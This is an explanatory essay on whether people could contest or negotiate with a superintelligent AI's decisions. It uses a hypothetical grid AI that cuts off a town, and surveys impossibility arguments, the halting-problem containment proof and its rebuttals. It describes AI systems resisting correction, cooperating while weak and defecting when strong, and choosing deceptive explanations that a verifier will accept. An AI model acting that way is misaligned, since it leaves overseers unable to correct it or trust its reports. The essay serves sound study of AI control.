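# Superintelligence and the human ability to contest its decisions

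## What would it mean to contest a superintelligent AI's decision?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom established in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, though several large companies are trying. One worry is that people would be unable to challenge a superintelligence's decisions or negotiate with it. In its strong form, the worry is that the difference in intelligence would by itself make this impossible, so neither careful engineering nor good laws would help.

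Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 as a book title. Definitions still differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires an AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer, which leaves out most actual jobs. Unlike a superintelligence, an AGI under either definition would be roughly our peer, though perhaps a very fast one.

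Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. An AI with excellent aims might resist a correction that it judged mistaken, and one with poor aims might still stop on request. Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Principals often delegate because the agent knows more than they do, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the agent did the job well.

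### A town without power

Suppose a country has handed its electricity grid to a superintelligent AI. The AI decides which power stations run, how much current each line carries and, when supply falls short, who loses power. One January evening it cuts off a town, and the residents want the decision reversed.

The AI's principal is the government, and the town lives with the result. Corrigibility therefore does not settle the town's case, since an AI that fully obeys the energy ministry can leave the town without power for as long as the ministry likes. Alignment does not settle it either, because a well-aligned AI might have had an excellent reason to cut the power. Grid operators sometimes disconnect customers on purpose to keep a shortage from bringing down the whole network. The town may be wrong to object, so it needs a way to find out whether the decision was justified, and a remedy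 if it was not.

To contest the decision, the townspeople have to notice it, assess it, object to it and get it reversed.

When the lights go out, people notice the outage, but they may blame a storm or a failed transformer and never learn that there was a decision to contest. Decisions that take effect slowly are even harder to notice. If the AI had sent maintenance crews elsewhere for ten years, the line to the town would be the weakest in the region, and cutting it might by then be the only sensible choice.

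To assess the cut, the town must know the state of the grid that evening and what would have happened without the cut. The AI keeps the records of the grid's state. Working out what would have happened requires simulating the network and judging the risks, which might include a chain of failures 300 kilometres away that no human engineer would have foreseen. The town can hire engineers and consult other AI systems, and it may be able to find a flaw in the AI's reasoning without redoing all of it. Still, the capability gap, meaning how much more capable an AI is than the people dealing with it, affects this step most directly.

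Objecting takes less intelligence. The town needs somebody with a duty to answer, such as a regulator or a court, and it needs the answer before the pipes freeze. But intelligence still matters, because a far more capable system might persuade the town to drop its complaint, and the townspeople might be unable to tell whether its arguments were any good.

Finally, someone has to restore the town's electricity against the AI's judgment. A court order is enough if the AI obeys courts. Otherwise, engineers have to reach a switch and then run the network by hand, which they may no longer know how to do after twenty years of automation. In that case, shutting down the AI would black out the entire country, including the town, so the option would be of little use because nobody would dare to take it.

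A failure at any step normally stops the process, but a rule can sometimes stand in for a missing step. A law that reconnected every town after six hours would reverse the decision without anyone assessing it, but it would also reverse good decisions.

### Negotiation as a separate ability

To negotiate, the town needs something to offer or withhold. It might agree to idle its smelter at peak hours in return for a guaranteed supply, or bar the grid's repair crews from a substation on its land. How hard it can push depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The town can wait if it has its own gas turbine, but not if its hospital is without heat. The AI's outside option matters just as much. If the AI can route power around the substation within a week, barring the crews gives the town almost no leverage.

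None of this requires the town to understand why the AI cut the supply. A trade union can win a pay rise without being able to run the company, and a taxpayer can overturn a tax bill on appeal without any bargaining power over the tax office. Evidence about people's ability to find errors in a decision is therefore weak evidence about their ability to bargain over it, and vice versa. People who miss an AI's errors in an experiment may still have bargaining power, and a town with a strong bargaining position may have no idea whether it got a fair deal.

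### Hard, impossible for now, or structurally impossible

People can easily confuse claims of very different strength about whether humans could contest a superintelligence's decisions. The weakest claim is that doing so would be slow, expensive and usually unsuccessful, as when a small firm sues a large one.

A stronger claim is that contesting a superintelligent AI's decision is impossible with present methods, meaning that nobody now knows how to do it. New methods can make such a claim false. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from starlight.

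Structural impossibility is an even stronger claim. It means that the failure follows from the capability gap itself, however the system or the institutions are designed. No switch, audit, court or rival AI could then give the town a real chance to contest the decision.

Experiments can show that contesting a superintelligent AI's decisions is hard, or that every known method fails. They cannot show that it is structurally impossible, because an untried method might work. That conclusion requires an argument with premises about what superior intelligence makes possible. Reliable success against an enormous intelligence gap would refute the structural claim, but success against a small gap would not, since the claim might hold only above some threshold. The size of the gap therefore matters, as does whether anyone can measure it.

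### Measuring a capability gap

The best-known yardstick comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system in which only the difference between two players counts. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An Elo gap of 200 points gives the weaker side 24%, a gap of 400 gives it 9%, and a gap of 800 gives it 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two sides' scores by ten.

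In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to AI. They had language models play games in which a "Guard", typically the less capable side, tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They then used the win rates to calculate two ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

The Elo formula never gives the weaker side an expected score of zero. Even at a gap of 1,200 points, the weaker side can expect about one point in a thousand games. An Elo gap can therefore represent any degree of difficulty short of impossibility, so a claim that winning is impossible needs a further argument. Repeated play also helps the weaker side, since a player with a 1% chance of winning each game has about a 63% chance of winning at least one of a hundred independent games. This is little comfort to the town, because it may get only one appeal,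 and a hundred appeals on the same grounds to the same AI would hardly be independent.

Another difficulty is that a rating holds only for the game and the pool of players that produced it. Engels and colleagues deal with this by separating general skill from skill at a particular task. In their model, task skill stays flat until general skill reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once more general skill no longer helps. A toddler is below the minimum for chess and loses every game, while two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe always draw because neither can play any better.

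They tested the idea on a simple counting game, in which players take turns raising a number by one to four and the first to say 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. As general skill rose, skill at the game followed the expected plateau, climb and second plateau, with some outliers among the weaker models. The steepness of the climb is a separate quantity, which measures how much task skill increases with each point of general skill.

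Contesting the power cut involves several such games. Anyone can see whether a street has light, so extra intelligence gives almost no advantage there. But the best possible forecast of how failures would cascade across a large network may be far better than any that people could make. The town could therefore match the AI on one question and have no chance on another, even though the general gap in intelligence is the same.

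It is also doubtful that general intelligence fits on a single scale. In people it partly does. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same kind of analysis to AI models' scores on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when systems specialised in step-by-step reasoning arrived. The comparison covers only eight earlier models and four later ones, so the drop is suggestive at best.

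An average can hide weaknesses behind strengths. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p. At p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and lower values penalise imbalance more. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its ordinary mean is 90, but its geometric mean (p = 0) is 0. A town looking for something it can still do better than the AI would be most interested in the tenth ability.

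In a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single score with separate scores for ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking) and social cognition. Each score would be the share of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This describes a system near the human level better than a single score does. But it can't show how far a superintelligence exceeds people, because a system that outperforms everyone in the sample could be slightly or vastly better than they are. The Elo scale has no such ceiling, but using it requires choosing a game.

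### Where AI stands in late 2026

Today's AI systems have very uneven abilities, usually described as "jagged". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival AGI definitions, concludes that the systems of 2025 fall short of the "well-educated adult" standard because it requires matching such a person across the whole range of abilities. Those systems were conspicuously weak in long-term memory.

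The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, but its breakdown shows differences that the overall score hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 has since set an overall record of 174. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

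AI beats people on a growing number of benchmarks, and its strengths extend beyond code. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, contained no major errors that Mollick could find, and would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull, and the model did not detect that it was dull. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI.

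Real jobs show AI models' weaknesses better than benchmarks do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Fable 5, matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of real freelance projects. That is low, but it is up from a best score of 2.5% when the test first came out.

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and stressed that this still counts as failing the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at basic charts for Epoch to drop that task from the test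 and partly automate it.

Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the employee standard on real tasks from Epoch's work. Even the best overall score on that index therefore doesn't prove that a system can do the job of one research group's staff.

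## How does the argument for impossibility run, and has it been proved?

Nobody can test the impossibility claim on today's uneven AI systems, so the case for it rests on argument. The underlying worry is about as old as computing. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who accepted in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but expected people to feel humbled even so. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence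 explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "technological singularity" in a 1993 essay. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats it as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He argued that if you thought a million times faster than your jailers, then within a few years of your own time you could come up with helpful advice that would also set you free.

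In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI that improved quickly enough might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all other actors, before any rival caught up. It might also cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He called this the gorilla problem.

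The bleakest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. Among its evidence, it cites the board game Go, where within about a year computers went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the same case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

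Even MIRI does not claim structural impossibility. It expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", which is a claim about present methods. In remarks collected in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), Yudkowsky says that whenever he calls something impossible, he means "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof. He also objects that a claim of theoretical impossibility would have to cover every possible mind design. He would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failed attempts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, does defend the claim of structural impossibility.

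### The argument in five premises

These authors were mostly writing about survival and control, but their reasoning supplies an argument about contesting decisions:

1. AI will come to exceed people by a large margin in nearly all intellectual domains.
2. This capability gap will give the AI power over people.
3. People cannot evaluate decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow.
4. The AI will have no reason to yield when people object or offer terms.
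5. Once people have lost the ability to overrule the AI, they cannot get it back.

If all five hold, people can neither challenge a superintelligence nor negotiate with it, and the situation is permanent.

A challenge to an AI's decision can fail because people don't understand it or because they can't enforce their objection. If people cannot evaluate the AI's decisions, the town that lost its electricity cannot form a well-founded objection, even if the AI would obey a court at once. If the AI is powerful and has no reason to yield, the town may have a perfect case and still not get its electricity back. The part of the argument about challenging decisions therefore requires a large gap. It also requires either that people cannot evaluate the AI's decisions or that the AI is powerful and refuses to yield.

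Negotiation does not require the town to follow the AI's reasoning, so the half of the argument about negotiation does not need premise 3. It depends more on premise 4, because it works only if the AI has no use for anything that people could offer or withhold. An AI that needed even one thing from people would have a reason to make a deal. Poor understanding would still hurt the town, which might not notice if the AI broke the agreement.

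Premise 5 rules out the usual remedy for a failed appeal or negotiation, which is to learn from the failure and do better next time. Neither half of the argument depends on it to explain why a single attempt fails.

The conclusion is structural only if the premises hold however people design the AI, and the premise that the AI will not yield looks least likely to meet that condition. A corrigible AI yields because its developers made it that way, and the size of the capability gap between it and humans does not determine whether they succeed. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably corrigible, but that is again a limit of present methods.

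The claim that people cannot evaluate what they cannot follow is more promising, since redesigning the AI would not remove human limits. But people can evaluate some decisions by their results, as a patient can tell that she woke from an anaesthetic without knowing how it works. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a proof that people cannot predict what a smarter system will do, but also remarks on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes that this proof rules out precise and consistent prediction, though it leaves room for occasional predictions that are imperfect but good enough. Experiments are needed to find out how well people can check work they could not have done themselves.

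*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes two typical statements of the premise about power. Yudkowsky argues that restraining or punishing AIs is unlikely to work in the long run because they would improve themselves too quickly for people to react. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that AI could defeat all of humanity combined if something pointed it at that goal, though an AI with that much power could still yield. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes that intelligence brings such power, arguing that intelligence only helps a system choose among the actions open to it, while control over infrastructure gives it new ones.

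### Gorillas, chess players and conquered empires

Because no one has met a superintelligence, people on all sides reason from cases they know.

Gorillas are far stronger than humans, but their future depends on what humans decide to do with forests. They cannot object to a logging permit or bargain over it. This supports the idea that a large enough gap in intelligence removes the ability to object or bargain, even without hostility. But the less intelligent party need not fare badly. Mountain gorillas number just over a thousand, and their population has grown for decades because people chose to protect them.

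The obvious difference is that gorillas did not design humans. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, concede that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but add that people have one key advantage because they decide the system's goals. Russell's version of the analogy partly anticipates this reply, since the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the human lineage and gained no control over it. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how closely the finished system reflects its developer's intentions. The analogy fails at its most important point if training an AI resembles engineering, but much of it still holds if training is more like breeding.

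Gorillas also have no writing, courts or machines, and they cannot recruit one human to check on another, whereas people can use one AI to examine another's work. Gorillas lack the concept of a logging permit, but people can at least understand what a power cut is and ask for reasons. Some decisions may be as far beyond human concepts as permits are beyond a gorilla's, but we cannot tell from the analogy whether any are.

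A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a top engine without knowing which moves it will play. A beginner who could predict those moves would play as well as the engine. Yudkowsky often uses this example to answer people who demand to know exactly how an AI would defeat them, and it is a fair answer.

However, in chess both sides start with the same pieces, neither can get outside help, and the engine's only advantage is skill. Unequal starting positions can outweigh skill. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should beat even the best engine. A government that owns the power stations has a similar advantage in some ways, at least until it hands them over.

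Chess is also a bad model for negotiation, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. A player who is winning has no reason to accept a draw. The town and the grid's AI, however, might both benefit from idling the smelter at peak hours.

The European conquests of the Americas are examples from real politics. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. A small force with some advantages can evidently bring down an empire of millions before its people understand what is happening.

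But the conquerors and the conquered were all human beings, with no general gap in intelligence between them, so the conquests are evidence about steel, horses, ships and disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and the Inca empire had just fought a civil war. The conquerors also relied on local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others fought alongside Cortés, and without them he would very probably have lost. An AI that depended on human helpers would be vulnerable to their refusal, but it might find willing ones, as Cortés easily did among people who hated the Aztecs more than they feared him.

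The Spanish conquests also don't support a general claim that the weaker side cannot negotiate. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold for his freedom, and Pizarro took it and had him executed. But the Tlaxcalans won privileges from the Spanish crown that lasted for generations, and the Mapuche of southern Chile fought Spain for so long that in 1641 it agreed to a frontier with them. Drawing lessons only from Mexico and Peru means selecting the cases in which the stronger side won quickly.

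### A proof from the halting problem

Analogies can at best make impossibility plausible. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out to prove it for one task, deciding in advance whether a program will harm people.

The proof relies on a result from the 1930s. Some computer programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church showed that no program can always determine which a given program will do. Suppose such a halt-checker existed. Then somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single procedure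 gives the right answer in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would also be a perfect halt-checker:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
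3. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts, so Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.
4. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No program can do that, so there is no such harm-checker.

The argument applies this to a superintelligence by assuming that its program can simulate any other program, that its input (the state of the world) may contain any program, and that it has at least one way of harming people.

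The proof is valid, but it does not depend on the AI being more capable than the people checking it. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary laptop connected to a hospital's drug pumps meets the same assumptions. A superintelligent checker would fail just as a human one would, even when examining very unintelligent programs. The theorem therefore does not show that people lose the ability to contest decisions because an AI is much smarter than they are.

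Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war. But they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning. Alfonseca also told Yuan (2021) that full control of human-level AI would be impossible too, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Probably nobody can, but people still contest each other's decisions every day.

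The published paper claims less than its reputation suggests. A 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, declared containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might, at best, leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, omits this qualification.

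A checker that errs on one program in a billion works very well on programs chosen at random, but it offers little protection against an opponent who searches for the ones it gets wrong. The capability gap matters here, because a more capable system would be better at that search. The theorem does not address how often it would succeed, which is a practical question.

The theorem also requires the checker to be right in both directions. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through, but it is useless. Cautious checkers fall between these extremes. They approve only programs they can prove harmless, so they reject some harmless ones. A country might accept those rejections for its electricity grid. *No finite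 rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about such rejections by gatekeepers for AI agents.

People also usually contest a decision after it has been made. The AI has already finished the computation that cut off the town, so nobody needs to ask whether it will halt. If the AI's computers kept a full record, engineers could in principle replay it step by step. That might take a very long time, and the engineers might not understand what they saw, but undecidability would not stop them. A switch can also work without predicting anything.

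### Programs that people build to be checkable

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, although no procedure can check every program, engineers can check a particular one, especially if they wrote it with checking in mind. They have done this for an entire operating system. The researchers also argue that an AI's designers could prevent it from running arbitrary programs, which would make the key assumption false.

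I think this reply succeeds against the theorem.

It is less reassuring about the systems that companies build. The leading AI models of 2026 routinely write and run their own programs, and their developers did not choose the models' inner workings with verification in mind. The CSER researchers themselves warn that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and call this a great potential source of risk.

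Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, turned the reply into a design proposal. They accept that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose that developers start from a finite set of components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Developers can then build an unlimited number of AIs that are safe by construction.

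The essential requirement is that the AI always halts. A standard neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, someone could in theory test all 2^L possible inputs, but this would take far too long for any realistic L. Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, a "judge" function that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

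Running the network in a loop can destroy the guarantee. An AI agent calls its model repeatedly, feeding each result into the next call, and may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty that grows with running time until continuing is no longer worthwhile. The counter seems safer, since the penalty only works if the agent actually pursues the score that includes it.

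They stress that halting only makes an AI's alignment possible to check and does not make the AI aligned. They also assume that somebody has already written the judge. For the power cut, the judge would have to decide whether the AI's order was justified, which the townspeople cannot do. The proposal removes the logical obstacle but does not help people make that judgment.

The Busy Beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty, has since shown how far case-by-case checking can go. The problem is to find the most steps a very simple program with n internal states can run before it halts, and no procedure solves it for every n. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer. About 40 five-state programs were still unresolved in 2021, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that inspecting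 a superintelligence would be harder still. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) then gave a computer-checked proof that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts, using methods that each handle a large family of programs and individual proofs for 13 others.

The same work shows how quickly the difficulty grows. One six-state program takes so many steps to halt that no computer could run it to the end. Another program, with 25 states, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim about prime numbers, is false. Small programs can be extremely hard to check if nobody designed them to be easy to check.

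Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem remains even for machines that halt. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to search. But no algorithm can certify that a safety property holds across every possible finite system, and an AI that rewrites itself may turn into any of them.

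Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem concerns that rewriting. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the halting result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. He applies it to the property of staying safe after the next modification, and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will remain safe. He argues that supervision by another AI does not help, because any AI capable of supervising the system would itself need a supervisor.

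Gumbau Mezquita then infers that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which is more than the theorem supports. A program whose first version prints 1, whose second version prints 2, and so on, changes forever, yet anyone can prove that it will never print a word. Developers could similarly allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such techniques sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, and they might well make an AI less useful. He also says that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

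### Wider claims of uncontrollability

Yampolskiy goes beyond the problem of checking programs and argues that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over to the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order.

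He argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" would disobey by obeying and obey by disobeying, so there is at least one order it cannot follow. Delegated control fails because it puts the AI in charge. He treats the other two as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves very little. Brcic and Yampolskiy list it as holding only "under degenerate conditions", and observe that the same proof applies to humans and even to self-control. Soldiers cannot obey that order either, but armies still function. The townspeople's order to restore their electricity is not paradoxical.

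Yampolskiy's more serious argument is about whether control can be guaranteed over time. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a podcast interview in which he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and a fatal error would leave no second chance. The argument therefore depends on premise 5, that the loss is permanent.

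A small risk adds up if it recurs every year. A 1% chance of fatal failure each year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But survival is still likely if the risk is low enough or falls fast enough. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving the century is 99%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of never failing would be about 98%. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but it doesn't follow that permanent safety is unlikely.

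He also borrows from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. Ashby and Roger Conant later proved that the simplest optimal controller must contain a model of what it controls. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. Unlike the halting proof, this argument depends on the capability gap. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the modelling theorem covers only optimal controllers, and an adequate one may not need a model. One response can also deal with many disturbances. Even if the AI had a thousand ways to cut off the town, a local gas turbine would counter nearly all of them.

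Brcic and Yampolskiy add a result of their own about explanations, which is the formal result closest to the town's problem. Unless the verifier can examine the whole computation behind a decision, many explanations will fit what it sees. An AI that writes its own explanations can pick one that the verifier will accept, and the better it understands the verifier, the more bad decisions it can get approved. Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that the problem worsens as the real process becomes more complex relative to the explanation. The grid's AI could tell the town a convincing story about a chain of failures 300 kilometres away that fits every record the town can read, when the real reason was something else.

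The argument is presented as a proof sketch, and it assumes that the AI benefits from deceiving the verifier. Deception is harder when someone else supplies the explanation, because the AI must then anticipate the explainer as well as the verifier. The town would therefore do well to get its account of the power cut from an engineer or an AI system that the grid's AI does not control.

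## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Premise 2 is that a large capability gap gives an AI enough power over people to ignore even a well-founded objection. Hardly anyone denies that intelligence helps, but people disagree about how much power extra intelligence brings and whether humans can make up for having less of it with time, machinery or greater numbers.

### The case for separating the two

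The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence. Power in this sense comes largely from technology, which people can own and operate. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

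The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar argument from history in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, but people's brains are no better than those of hunter-gatherers. Newton did not need to be cleverer than Archimedes to achieve more, because he had more earlier work to build on. If accumulated knowledge gave people their power, a more intelligent newcomer would not automatically be more powerful.

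Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little, so some minimum of intelligence evidently matters a great deal. Developers also train modern AI on much of what people have written down, so it can build on earlier work such as Newton's, as people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can define intelligence well across species or measure it on one scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answers with a parody. The same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a human, because height, weight and volume give different rankings, yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger. This answers the objection about measurement but not the point about power, since a jumbo jet is larger than an air traffic controller but still needs the controller's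 permission to land.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, lists six premises behind Bostrom's argument: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers still have plenty of room to improve, an artificial mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. Together, these premises lead to a very fast and very intelligent machine, but they do not include the claim that intelligence brings power.

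One of Ceglowski's counterexamples is Australia's 1932 campaign against emus that were ruining farmers' crops. Soldiers with machine guns hunted some 20,000 birds and gave up after killing fewer than a thousand. But fences and bounties later worked much better, so an advantage in intelligence may not bring success until the second or third attempt.

### Chaos, slow experiments and diminishing returns

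Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that an AI far outperforms every human in many fields, and ask whether it would beat people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term plans to work well. Similarly, the best weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb for a few days ahead, but beyond some horizon no amount of computing helps.

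Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, but earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

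In the same data, average scores rose with the size of the firm a man ran, so intelligence may help leaders. More importantly, the sample included only humans, and we can infer little about a system more intelligent than all of them from differences of one standard deviation between Swedes.

Chaos also limits planning more than reacting. Nobody can forecast next month's gusts, but a pilot who corrects course ten times a second will fly better than one who does so once a minute. Running an electricity grid consists largely of such corrections. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people in software engineering and hacking, the skills that matter most if the town and the AI ever fight over the controls.

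People in human–AI teams may also stop contributing. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human partners no longer helped. A human chief executive with AI advisers might keep up with an all-AI firm only because of the advisers. People would then keep their power as long as the advisers stayed loyal.

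Narayanan and Kapoor add that the physical and social world slows learning. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Testing drugs or economic policies requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will allow such experiments to speed up much.

AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns inefficiently from experience, which could improve. This seems right for driving but is less convincing for medicine, where a more capable designer could not speed up a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

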